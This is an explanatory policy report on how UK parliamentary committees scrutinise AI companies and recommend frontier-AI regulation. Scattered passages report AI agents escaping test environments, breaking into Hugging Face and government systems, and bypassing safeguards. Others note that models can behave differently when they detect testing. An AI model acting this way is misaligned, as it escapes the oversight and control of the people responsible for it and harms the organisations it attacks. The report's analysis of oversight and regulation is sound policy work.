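Lying to a committee under oath can lead to a criminal trial, but a conviction would be very difficult. Prosecutors would have to prove that the statement was false, that it mattered to the inquiry and that the witness knew it was false or did not believe it. One person's word against the witness's would not be enough. An answer such as "we take safety extremely seriously" could not support a prosecution, because nobody can prove it false.

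Article IX is a further obstacle to prosecution, and would also have been one if the 2022 draft bill had covered false evidence. Parliament clearly intended witnesses to stand trial for lying under the 1871 Act, so prosecutors could argue that it had already made an exception to Article IX. Evans, who advised the Commons on privilege for years, thought it "almost impossible to work out" how the courts could apply the offence, and suggested leaving it alone. But his memorandum to the Committee of Privileges also said that a new law should make deliberately misleading a committee a crime in itself, though he admitted that this would be much harder to prove than a failure to turn up.

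### The News International case

The best-known modern case of misleading a committee began with phone hacking at the News of the World, a Sunday newspaper owned by News International. In January 2007 a court jailed the paper's royal editor, Clive Goodman, and a private detective, Glenn Mulcaire, for intercepting voicemails. The company maintained that Goodman was the only journalist involved.

In July 2009 the Guardian reported that the company had secretly paid a large sum to settle a claim by Gordon Taylor, the head of the footballers' union. Taylor had no obvious connection with a royal editor. His lawyers had obtained an email of transcribed hacked messages marked "for Neville", apparently Neville Thurlbeck, the News of the World's chief reporter.

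The Commons culture committee called the paper's editor, Colin Myler, and its legal manager, Tom Crone, that month. They told MPs that they had seen no evidence that other staff were involved. The committee doubted this. Its report in early 2010 complained of "collective amnesia" among the company's witnesses, but the committee could not prove that anyone had lied.

The proof came instead from victims' lawsuits, further reporting by journalists and a new police investigation, which opened in 2011, the year the paper closed. In 2012 the committee accused Crone, Myler and Les Hinton, the company's former executive chairman, of misleading it. It made the same accusation against the company, partly because the company had failed to disclose documents that would have helped to expose the truth.

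Court cases and an election delayed the verdict until September 2016, as Evans recounts. The Committee of Privileges would uphold an allegation only if it was "significantly more likely than not" to be true, a higher standard than an ordinary civil court uses. It concluded that Crone and Myler had answered falsely about what they knew of other employees' involvement, and that Crone had also misled MPs about the Taylor settlement. It did not find Hinton or the company in contempt.

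The House admonished the two men that October, more than seven years after they gave evidence. The committee had ruled out any harsher penalty at the start, and Evans thought this was partly to make the dispute less like a lawsuit. He doubted that the men would have "got off so lightly" if they had misled a court. He knew of no solid evidence that any witness had lied to a committee since, but he had seen plenty who were evasive or insolent, and he did not think the distant prospect of a reprimand worried them.

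### The reassuring but incomplete answer

An AI company is more likely to leave something out than to lie. Suppose an executive tells MPs that his company tests every model thoroughly before release and works closely with AISI. Both statements might be true even if AISI had run out of time and the company's own testers had asked for another month. The committee would get the wrong impression, but it would be very hard to prove he had committed a contempt.

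The News International case suggests that a policy executive who misleads a committee would risk contempt only if he had known about the problem and denied it. Crone had handled the Taylor claim himself, so the Committee of Privileges could compare his answers with what he must have seen. An executive who has never read the test results can pass on a misleading summary in good faith. A company that sends him therefore runs less risk of contempt than one that sends the head of testing, but MPs learn less.

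The company itself runs hardly any risk. The culture committee accused News International of withholding documents, which is close to what an AI company would be doing, and the accusation failed. Anthropic's August statement about how much AI was speeding up its research was accurate but reassuring, and nobody could plausibly call it a contempt if an executive repeated it to MPs.

An open refusal, such as the one in White's letter about the METR report, is better for a committee than a smooth answer that hides an omission. MPs may dislike the refusal, but they know that something is missing and can keep asking for it.

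Article IX also stops anyone in Britain from suing a company over misleading evidence to MPs. It does not bind American courts, so shareholders there might be able to use the same evidence to sue a company for deceiving them. For Alphabet and Meta, whose shares trade in New York, such a lawsuit could be a more serious threat than a reprimand from the House of Commons.

A committee can make omissions riskier for witnesses by asking narrower questions. A witness asked "Do you test your models thoroughly?" can easily say yes and leave out any problems. It is much harder to mislead the committee without lying if the question is "Did anyone responsible for testing advise against releasing this model, or ask for more time?" If the witness says he doesn't know, the committee can ask for a written answer signed by the person who does.

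## What committees have concluded about AI safety since 2023

Four select committee inquiries have reported on AI regulation since 2023, and none was satisfied with the government's approach. The Commons science committee found that some AI companies had not kept a promise to let the government test their models, while the Lords communications committee thought ministers focused too much on remote dangers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights was mainly concerned with people whom AI systems had already harmed. The BIST Committee's report of November 2026 was the first of the four to base its case for new law mainly on the dangers of frontier models.

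### The Commons science committee and the Bletchley promise

The Commons science committee opened its inquiry into AI governance in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In January 2023 Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, told MPs that AI more capable than people could kill everyone. The committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, August 2023), included this possibility without endorsing it. Existential risk came last in its list of twelve challenges, which began with bias and privacy. The committee said only that if the threat was real, governance would have to protect national security.

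The committee still wanted legislation quickly. It asked for a narrow AI bill in the King's Speech that November, because an election was approaching and a later bill might not become law until late 2025. It also asked the government for a "gap analysis" of whether existing regulators had the powers they needed.

The UK held the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November 2023. Six days later, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Matt Clifford, who had been Rishi Sunak's representative for the summit, and Emran Mian, a senior official (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Greg Clark, the committee's chair, later described the companies as having agreed to submit new models to the AI Safety Institute. At the time of the session the institute was only days old, so the witnesses could not yet say whether the companies would do so.

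By May 2024, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*, the committee had found that some developers had not given the institute access to their models for pre-release testing, which was supposed to be a focus of its work. Politico had reported a month earlier that Google DeepMind was the only leading company to have allowed anything close to early access. Clark wanted whoever won the coming election to publicly name any company that withheld a model from the institute, according to the press notice on Wired-Gov.

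Publicity was a mild remedy for a broken agreement. It could embarrass a company, but the government would have to publicise the breach while still wanting that company to cooperate on its next model. The committee did establish, within seven months of the Bletchley summit, that the voluntary system had failed at its main task. Later arguments about statutory access start from that finding.

On regulation, the committee had become more cautious since 2023. It now accepted that leaving AI to the regulators of each sector was the right approach, and asked the next government to be ready to legislate if gaps appeared, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports that the regulators told MPs they were "well-placed to respond" to AI in their own sectors. This is weak evidence,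 because regulators are unlikely to tell Parliament that they can't do their job. The committee welcomed the government's decision to do a gap analysis, which would have been a better test, but in February 2026 the AI minister said he had not seen such an analysis.

The committee was firmer about money. It judged that the £10 million ministers had promised regulators for AI was not enough, even compared with what the leading developers earned in the UK alone. Tech Monitor reported that it also suggested a levy on the industry. The committee changed its mind about how to handle the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can fully explain why some models produce the answers they do. Clark thought regulators should test a model's outputs and worry less about explaining how it produces them, which is roughly what AISI does.

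### The Lords inquiry into large language models

The Lords communications committee ran its inquiry between July 2023 and February 2024, while the government's attitude to AI was changing. A white paper in March 2023 had presented AI mainly as an opportunity, and by November ministers were hosting a summit about its dangers. Baroness Stowell, the chair, asked Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, whether the aim was to make the UK a hub for safety or to profit from the technology. He replied that there might be "a false dichotomy between regulation, safety and innovation", according to the transcript published by UK Parliament.

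In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that government policy on AI safety had become too narrowly focused on catastrophe. It called "apocalyptic concerns" about human existence exaggerated, as Research Live (2024) reported. The near-term security risks it listed were cyber-attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation.

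The report was more careful than those headlines suggested, because it gave timeframes for its judgements. It defined a catastrophe as an event killing more than 1,000 people in the UK and costing tens of billions of pounds. It said a catastrophe was unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out. It also said a threat to humanity's existence was almost certain not to arise in that time and was highly unlikely within a decade.

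The three-year forecast runs to February 2027 and has held so far. The committee was also right to count cyber-attacks among the more immediate dangers. The Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) records Andy Burnham confirming on 30 November that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions the previous Friday. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

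The Lords committee thought ministers worried too much about catastrophe, but it wanted tougher rules than the Commons science committee did. These positions are consistent, because an unlikely disaster can still justify precautions. The committee called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models and thought it naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. It was also troubled that there were no agreed warning signs that a catastrophe was becoming more likely. techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a summary by the technology industry's trade body, adds that peers wanted stronger powers for regulators and a review of legal liability.

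The committee warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* reports that Ian Hogarth, who chaired the AI Safety Institute, had described private companies as defining the frontier of the technology themselves, with a potential conflict of interest. If the companies know most about the models, ministers will hire from them and take their advice, so the rules can favour the companies even if nobody is corrupt.

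Peers saw a particular danger in the rivalry between developers that publish their models for anyone to download and those that keep them closed, since each side wanted rules that favoured it. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the committee proposed making competition an explicit aim of AI policy and introducing stronger governance and transparency in the science department and the institute. By September 2026 Clifford, who represented the government at Bletchley, had taken a job with Anthropic, which makes the warning look stronger now than it did then.

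### The human rights committee

The Joint Committee on Human Rights opened its inquiry in July 2025. Its witnesses included Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies how people use AI at work, and Roman Yampolskiy, a University of Louisville computer scientist who has argued for years that nobody will be able to control superintelligent AI. The chair introduced Yampolskiy's session by quoting Stephen Hawking's fear that AI would redesign itself and supersede humanity, according to the committee's transcript. A later panel discussed how to build safety measures into AI systems.

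Little of Yampolskiy's subject reached the committee's main conclusions. Its summary does not mention extinction or loss of control. It concentrates on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, and the examples come from ordinary institutions:

- people using AI to make sexualised deepfake images of women and girls;
- prisons profiling inmates in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people;
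- employers' systems flagging workers for discipline without good cause;
- cameras recognising faces in public places without consent.

The choice is understandable. A human rights committee can show that a prisoner has suffered discrimination, and a law can give him a remedy. Yampolskiy's argument concerns systems that do not yet exist, and if he is correct, a right to compensation would help no one. The committee also finished taking evidence before the Hugging Face break-in became public, and said it might return to the subject because so much had happened since.

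The Joint Committee on Human Rights's central finding was that responsibility for harm should lie with whoever is best able to prevent it. Companies that develop AI can use contracts to pass liability to the organisations that deploy it, which often have less money and know less about how the system works. For example, a council might buy software, built on an American company's model, to help decide who gets social care. If the software discriminates against a resident, the resident will complain to the council, which had no part in training the model and may not be able to find out what went wrong.

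The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 recommendations, including a duty of due diligence on developers and a ban on emotion inference (software that guesses what people feel). The committee based its call for a new regulator on evidence from existing ones. Three regulators gave evidence in February 2026, and none had the power to approve an AI product before release. The committee concluded that many bodies dealt with some of the harm but none coordinated the work.

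In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. Setting policy is usually a job for ministers. The BIST Committee took a different view two months later, writing that the government, answerable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. Sobel also said that no country had an approach "fit for purpose", which is hard on the European Union, whose AI Act already bans several uses, including emotion inference at work and in schools.

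### Guardrails for growth

The BIST Committee agreed its report on 10 November 2026, four weeks after its hearing with the AI companies, and published it on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* argues that AI could make the country richer, but that people will not adopt it widely unless they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee based its assessment of the benefits on OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. The committee said this could mean up to £38 billion of extra output annually and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Both figures use the top of the OECD's range. At the bottom, the annual gain would be nearer £12 billion.

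There is solid evidence that AI agents escaped from test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. The committee's broader claim, that frontier AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage its risks, depends more on judgement. The answers it cites for this claim are numbered between 6 and 23, which suggests that they came from October's one-sided first panel.

The claim has since gained better support. According to Byrne's transcript of Burnham's evidence, AISI told the Prime Minister on 29 November that capabilities could outpace "the ability to oversee and control them", though it was "highly uncertain" about this. AISI's opinion is worth more than another campaigner's because it tests the models itself and has no bill to promote.

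### Setting limits and checking claims

The committee identified ten gaps in British AI policy. It listed the lack of an official definition of acceptable harm first because most of the other nine gaps depend on it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the leading developers promised to decide for themselves which risks would be intolerable, but the committee wants the government to decide.

Britain already limits risk in other industries. The Health and Safety Executive has long treated a one in 10,000 annual chance of death as about the most that an industrial site should impose on a member of the public. AI has no accident record for calculating such a number, so a limit would probably have to be based on what a model can do. For example, the law could treat a model as too dangerous to release if it gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. Testers can measure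 how much a model helps, though they would still disagree about how much help is "substantial".

The second gap is the lack of any legal power to get access to models, a stronger version of the science committee's 2024 finding. AISI had much better access by 2026, but the minister himself had called it "very tenuous" in July. The committee proposes a statutory power of access. This would matter most if a company decided that a particular model was too valuable or too embarrassing to share, a possibility that has worried MPs since Bletchley.

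The third is independent verification of what companies say about their own safety. Developers publish long documents on how they tested a model, but readers have to take most of the content on trust. Anthropic's redaction of METR's report, which became public after the committee had finished its own report, illustrates this problem.

The committee also suggested that Britain could make money by exporting AI assurance, the business of checking that AI systems are safe and reliable. It drew on an April hearing with Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning professor, and the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall. Britain has the expertise, but if developers choose and pay their own checkers, the checkers will have the same reason to be lenient that financial auditors have. A law on verification would need to specify who appoints them.

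### Inside the company

The fourth gap the committee found was too few controls on how companies train models, use them internally and keep them contained before release. The Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test, is evidence of this.

The committee wants enforceable containment, which might mean requiring a company to cut a test system off from the internet, keep records of what its agents do and prove to an inspector that these measures work. This is the hardest of the ten proposals for the UK to apply. A British inspector could visit Google DeepMind's offices but not a data centre in Texas, and the government could impose these requirements on an American developer only by attaching conditions to sales in Britain.

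Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before releasing a model. Giving AISI access leaves government testers to find any problems, whereas a duty to provide evidence would require the company to explain why it believes the model is safe, and the government could reject a poor explanation. Offshore oil operators have had such a duty since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988. They must submit a "safety case", a reasoned argument that they have identified the main hazards and dealt with them.

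The comparison is limited because engineers understand how gas pipes fail much better than anyone understands how models do. A model can also pass a test and then behave differently in use, particularly if it can detect that it is being tested. The committee's summary refers to "safety-proof evidence", and if that means proof, no developer could supply it. Requiring developers to show that they had run certain tests, and what they found, would be more realistic.

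The sixth proposal, compulsory incident reporting, probably offers the most benefit relative to the burden it imposes. The committee asked the companies in September whether they would accept this requirement, and recommended it in November. A company already knows when its agents have broken into another firm's computers, so reporting the incident adds little burden apart from embarrassment.

California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they threaten lives. Parliament could ask for the same report at the same time, which would add little paperwork for the companies. It is harder to decide which near misses to include. Too wide a definition would bring officials more reports of odd chatbot output than they could handle, but if only actual damage counts, the government will learn about dangerous failures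 too late.

### Stopping a model, and dealing with the damage

The seventh gap is the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The minister had admitted this to the same committee in July. A halt would keep the model out of banks, hospitals and government offices, where a failure could do the most damage in Britain, although the company could still release it in the United States and determined British users could still reach it. The power to restrict may prove more useful than the power to halt, because a regulator could block the one use that worried it and allow most others.

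The eighth issue is that a developer cannot reverse the release of a model's weights, and anyone can then remove the model's safeguards. The committee noted that Chinese developers increasingly publish their weights, and expected low prices to spread these models through the economy. It wants stronger safeguards for such releases. Parliament can do very little about a Chinese company with no British office except restrict how British organisations use its models. The proposal would therefore most affect companies like Meta and any British developer that wanted to publish its weights.

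Parliamentary committees have raised the ninth gap, liability and redress, before. The Commons science committee listed liability among its twelve challenges, the Lords wanted a legal review of it, and the human rights committee made it central. Anyone harmed by a frontier model has to work out whether the fault lay with the developer, the company that built a product on the model or the person using it. Clearer rules would help in ordinary cases but would do less to prevent or compensate for a catastrophe, because even a very rich company could not pay for the damage, and the threat of a lawsuit deters only people who expect to survive to face it.

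Whistleblower protection is the last proposal, but several of the others rely on it. A regulator cannot easily discover what a company left out of its safety evidence, but an employee who worked on the tests can, and she can report it if she will not lose her job for doing so.

### Five approaches to regulation

The committee did not think filling the ten gaps would be enough. It described five approaches that might all be necessary and warned that each had limitations on its own.

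Targeted legislation would deal with known risks and cover most of the ten gaps. Such laws are clear, but they address only dangers that people have already identified, and Parliament is slow to add new laws.

A statutory duty to prevent harm would be broader. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, for example, requires employers to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable and leaves them to work out how. An AI developer under a similar duty could not excuse an accident by pointing out that no rule had forbidden what it did. But the duty would be vague. Until courts had decided some cases, a developer would not know how much testing was enough, and "reasonable" usually means what the rest of the industry does.

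A framework of digital rights would protect individuals and give them remedies, which brings the committee close to the human rights inquiry. Criminalising the misuse of models would deal with people who use them to do harm deliberately. Neither measure would do much about loss of control. Rights help people after something has gone wrong, and a misuse offence would require someone who intended harm. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face.

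International agreement is the only one of the five approaches that could reach every developer, but it is also the one Parliament can influence least. The committee hopes for a convention on AI safety in 2027, when the UK holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

The committee asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. The request is sensible because a developer could otherwise face five sets of rules with five definitions of harm. But a government reluctant to legislate could publish the strategy instead of introducing a bill.

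### A regulator separate from AISI

Most of these powers would need a regulator to exercise them, and the proposed one would be separate from AISI. The committee praised AISI's testing and research and wants the government to protect the institute's access to models and ability to recruit.

A good argument for the separation is that companies show AISI unreleased models partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds. If AISI could also ban a model, companies would bring lawyers into their conversations with it. Aviation has a similar division, in which the Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed and the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces the rules. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that supports a narrow AI safety bill, also argued in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that AISI should remain a technical body and not become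 a regulator.

Keeping AISI separate from the regulator may protect it less than supporters of separation hope. If AISI passes its results to the regulator and the regulator acts on them, companies will treat the two as one body. If it doesn't, the regulator will have to repeat the tests with its own staff, who will be hard to hire because the few people in Britain outside AISI who could do the work can earn far more from the developers. The most likely compromise is for AISI to test and the regulator to decide, with a rule about which findings AISI must pass on, so that companies would at least know what the regulator will be told.

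### Objections to the November proposals

Ministers, peers and policy researchers had made most of the serious objections before the committee reported. The most familiar is that regulation would slow growth. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one peer said the government feared impeding growth and pointed to Europe, "where regulation has damaged innovation" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer argued, however, that regulation was "not antithetical to growth", and noted that ministers were already legislating on cybersecurity for every sector.

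Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* gives a more convincing reply than the committee's own claim that people will not use AI they do not trust, since hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots without waiting for a safety law. Ritchie argues that if Britain rebuilds its public services on models from a handful of American and Chinese companies, a fault in one model will affect every service built on it, so the country needs minimum standards more as it adopts more AI. He compares this with the light regulation of banks before 2008, which looked good for business until the crash.

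Another peer in the June debate accepted the need for a law but not for a new body. According to Parallel Parliament, the peer wanted "a relatively short piece of legislation" giving existing regulators a duty to apply a set of principles, and did not want to still be discussing it in seven years, as had happened with online safety. The argument for speed is strong, because a new regulator needs premises, staff and guidance before it can act, and frontier models change several times a year. But no existing regulator oversees what happens inside a frontier laboratory, so a duty shared among them would not cover the place where the Hugging Face break-in began. A short bill on access and incident reporting, with the regulator to follow, would address both concerns.

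Ministers have raised two further objections. Narayan prefers to regulate "the vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use, which leaves room for the exception the committee is asking for. He also warned in July that a testing law might achieve less than AISI's good relations with the companies. That objection is harder to answer, but the risk of companies delaying or skipping a British release depends on how much a law demands. A company is unlikely to abandon a large market to avoid sending an incident report it already sends to California, but it might well do so to avoid a three-month wait for approval.

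The committee should perhaps worry most about the Lords' warning of regulatory capture, because rules written to restrain OpenAI and Google could end up protecting them. Start-ups and university groups cannot afford the safety cases, inspectors and lawyers that large developers can. Companies that sell access to closed models would also face less cheap competition if the rules restricted the publication of model weights. Parliament could limit the damage by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which very few organisations can afford to build. It would then need the definition of dangerous capability that the committee put first on its list, but most of the people best qualified to draft that definition work for the companies.

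### Where the four committees agree

The four inquiries started from different concerns, but three wanted developers to do something before release that the law does not currently require, and the fourth found that the voluntary approach was failing. The inquiries disagreed much more about catastrophic risk than about testing. The Lords report called fears like the BIST Committee's exaggerated but still makes much of the case for compulsory testing, so a government that thinks the BIST Committee too alarmed could use the Lords report's arguments instead.

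| | Commons science committee, 2023–24 | Lords communications committee, 2024 | Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026 | BIST Committee, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Name developers that refuse | Do not rely on voluntary commitments | Criticised the limits of testing by regulators before release | Statutory power |
| Mandatory testing | More testing of outputs, but no general legal duty | Yes, for high-risk models | Duty of due diligence on developers | Safety evidence before release |
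| Incident reporting | Not a headline proposal | Not a headline proposal | Not a headline proposal | Mandatory |
| Regulator | Existing regulators with more money; legislate if gaps appear | Existing regulators with stronger powers | New single AI regulator | New regulator, separate from AISI |
| Catastrophic risk | One of twelve challenges | Unlikely within three years; existential fears exaggerated | Little weight beside present harm to rights | A main reason to legislate |

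## Whether hearings have changed government policy

Ministers do not have to follow a select committee's recommendations. By convention the government replies to a report within two months, and it can accept a recommendation, reject it, or promise to keep the matter under review. Committees find a promise of review the most frustrating reply, because nobody can later show that ministers broke it.

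After the government replies, the committee can write back or call the minister to a follow-up hearing. A few reports are also debated. In the Commons, the Liaison Committee chooses which ones, according to Beyond the Vote's *Liaison Committee (Commons)*. Members can press a minister in the chamber during these debates, but the debates do not make a recommendation binding either.

Debates on committee reports can also come very late. The Lords debated the communications committee's report on large language models on 21 November 2024, more than nine months after it was published and under a different government. Lord Knight of Weymouth said that most members left technology to "a small group of usual suspects" and that he wished more members would read the report (Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024)).

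That year's election also affected the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which finished its AI report just before Parliament dissolved. The committee addressed the report to whoever won, as it explained in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

At the end of 2026, the government replies that matter most are those to the Joint Committee on Human Rights and the BIST Committee. The Joint Committee published its report on 14 September, so a reply was due by mid-November. It is unclear whether ministers met that deadline. Their reply to the BIST Committee's report of 18 November is not due until mid-January 2027, though they have already said a good deal publicly about its likely contents.

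### Guaranteed access to models

In May 2024 the science committee asked the next government to name any developer withholding its models, Rowe reported. The Labour government that took office that July effectively rejected the request in January 2026, when Narayan refused to say which of four companies had given access.

The number of companies giving AISI access rose from reportedly one in spring 2024 to the three that Narayan listed for the Business and Trade Committee in July 2026. He credited AISI's expertise, which is plausible, since companies benefit from testers who find real faults. The committees' complaints may also have helped by making refusal more embarrassing, but no company has said so.

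The BIST Committee wanted a legal right of access because companies may stop cooperating voluntarily. The government has offered more cooperation instead. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that Andy Burnham had asked companies to be transparent and was "offering the expertise" of AISI to help evaluate their models. Companies can decline this offer. AISI sees far more than it did when the science committee complained, but it has gained no legal right of access.

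### A law on frontier AI

In August 2023 the science committee asked the government to include a narrow AI bill in that November's King's Speech. Rishi Sunak said in October that he would not rush to regulate, and the speech contained no such bill. In February 2024 his government accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate on AI, but only once people understood the risks better.

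Labour at first went further, promising in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for the most powerful models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", according to the human rights committee's report, as quoted by Rijo. The list of bills published with the speech did not include one on AI. That November Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate the following year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding.

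The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had intended to publish a short bill within months of taking office, which would have required companies to hand over large models for AISI to test. They had hoped to publish it before Christmas, but Labour sources said they had delayed it to align with Donald Trump's new administration and because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the paper reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a bigger bill that would also cover copyright.

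No bill had appeared by early December 2026. The lapsed plan would have given the BIST Committee much of what it later asked for on access. Ministers seem to have dropped it because they were worried about Washington and about investment, not because they found fault with the committees' evidence. A select committee can do little to ease either worry.

The human rights committee tried again in September 2026, asking for a bill that would, among other things, prohibit very powerful systems able to evade human control. By then the government was speaking more openly about legislation. Narayan ruled nothing out in his letter to Byrne that month, but *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Officials told the BIST Committee much the same on 13 October.

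### Incident reporting

Committees took up incident reporting late, but the government's position changed faster on it than on any other subject. Onwurah and Byrne both raised it in September 2026. By 12 October, Narayan was considering a way to report near misses. By the end of November, after the BIST Committee had recommended a legal duty to report incidents, the Prime Minister was calling for developers to report them rapidly.

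The committees can't be credited with all of this. Narayan spoke the day before the company hearing, so he was not reacting to anything the witnesses said there. The break-in had also given ministers and MPs the same reason to worry at the same time. But Onwurah's letter and Byrne's questions probably made it harder for the minister to return to the Commons in October with nothing to say about incidents.

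The government's main legislation in this area is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025, long before either committee asked. Under it, organisations that run essential services, along with data centres and managed IT providers, would have to report serious cyber-attacks within 24 hours. The duty falls on the victim, so if an AI agent broke into a hospital's records, the hospital would have to report the attack but the agent's developer would not. Nor would the developer have to report an agent that escaped from a test and was caught before it did harm.

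An amendment could close that gap, and Narayan suggested in October that the bill might deal better with loss of control. But the only amendment the Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November was a commitment to review whether the bill should cover government services.

### The Prime Minister's evidence

Burnham gave his evidence to the Liaison Committee on 30 November, according to its transcript. It was his first appearance before the committee as Prime Minister. Fifteen committee chairs attended, including Byrne, Onwurah and Alex Sobel of the human rights committee, and they asked him 71 questions on many subjects.

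The first question was about the cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions three days earlier. Byrne then asked how the government would improve the country's defences and deal with AI systems that were advancing faster than anyone's ability to keep them safe. Burnham replied by reading from a letter that AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had sent him the day before.

Burnham picked out its warnings that AI was speeding up its own development and might advance faster than humans could control, though the directors were highly uncertain how far this would go. He added his own view that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

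The rest of the letter was more specific. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. AISI had also measured the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that this length had been doubling every eight months, that the doubling time had fallen below five months by February, and that the strongest models since then were improving even faster.

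Much of the evidence on AI research came from the companies. *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post by ai-monitor, reports that the directors cited OpenAI's figure that each of its researchers now directs almost six working days of AI agents' work for every day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. They also cited Anthropic's statement that AI leads 26 per cent of its research and development under human supervision, compared with less than one per cent in February. AISI would have had difficulty checking these figures because no law entitles it to see inside either company.

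The AI Security Institute published a longer explanation the same day. Its *Technical primer* says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The phrase "tipping point" in Burnham's press release is therefore stronger than his advisers' own language, though they plainly wanted him to take the possibility seriously.

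He then gave the chairs four principles:

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents rapidly.
- **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps from inside the labs.
- **AI for good.** Developers maximise the benefits and keep their models out of the hands of bad actors.

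Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed many of those in his committee's report. When he asked whether the labs would accept them, Burnham answered that "even they are becoming worried". Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", but made no commitment about what would happen to a company that ignored them.

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and new international standards that AISI will publish for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. He wants G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. That evening he sent the chairs a two-page letter on AI, which his office published as *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

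### The four principles and the ten gaps

The table sets the principles beside the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had identified twelve days earlier.

| Gap | Nearest principle | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of acceptable harm | None | Any limit, or a process for setting one |
| Legal power to get access to models | None | The power; AISI's help remains an offer |
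| Independent verification of safety claims | Verification | A duty on companies to admit the experts |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Control, in part | Particular measures, and an inspector |
| Safety evidence before release | Transparency and verification, in part | Any requirement that applies before release |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Transparency | The word "mandatory", and a deadline |
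| Power to restrict or halt deployment | None | The power |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | AI for good, in part | Any rule on publishing model weights |
| Liability and redress | None | Everything |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None | Everything |

Two of the ten gaps have a close match, three have a partial one and five have none. The committee wanted the government to be able to overrule a developer and halt a model. The principle of control falls short of that, because when Burnham spoke of being able to "intervene", he was describing people's control over AI systems, which a developer could claim to have provided with its own off switch.

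The fourth principle is the hardest to interpret. If Burnham meant that only trusted users should have the most capable models, he went further than the committee, which asked for stronger safeguards when developers publish model weights. Probably no one could keep a freely downloadable model away from bad actors. But he may have meant only that companies should vet their customers.

The largest omission is a commitment to legislate, even for the two gaps that match closely. Khan (2026) argues in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws."

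The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, whose department Byrne's committee shadows, removed much of the remaining doubt on 6 December. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported that he told the BBC it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away". Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) described him as rejecting a law that would require independent testing. His reason was that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models. His remarks followed a week of warnings about AI from the Prime Minister and MI6, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026).

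Reynolds was speaking in a television interview, and the government's formal reply could still differ. His argument is reasonable, but it does not apply to all ten recommendations. A law protecting whistleblowers in London would not delay a release, and a duty to report incidents applies after something has gone wrong. If the government's main objection is the risk of losing access to models, it could accept several of the recommendations without taking that risk.

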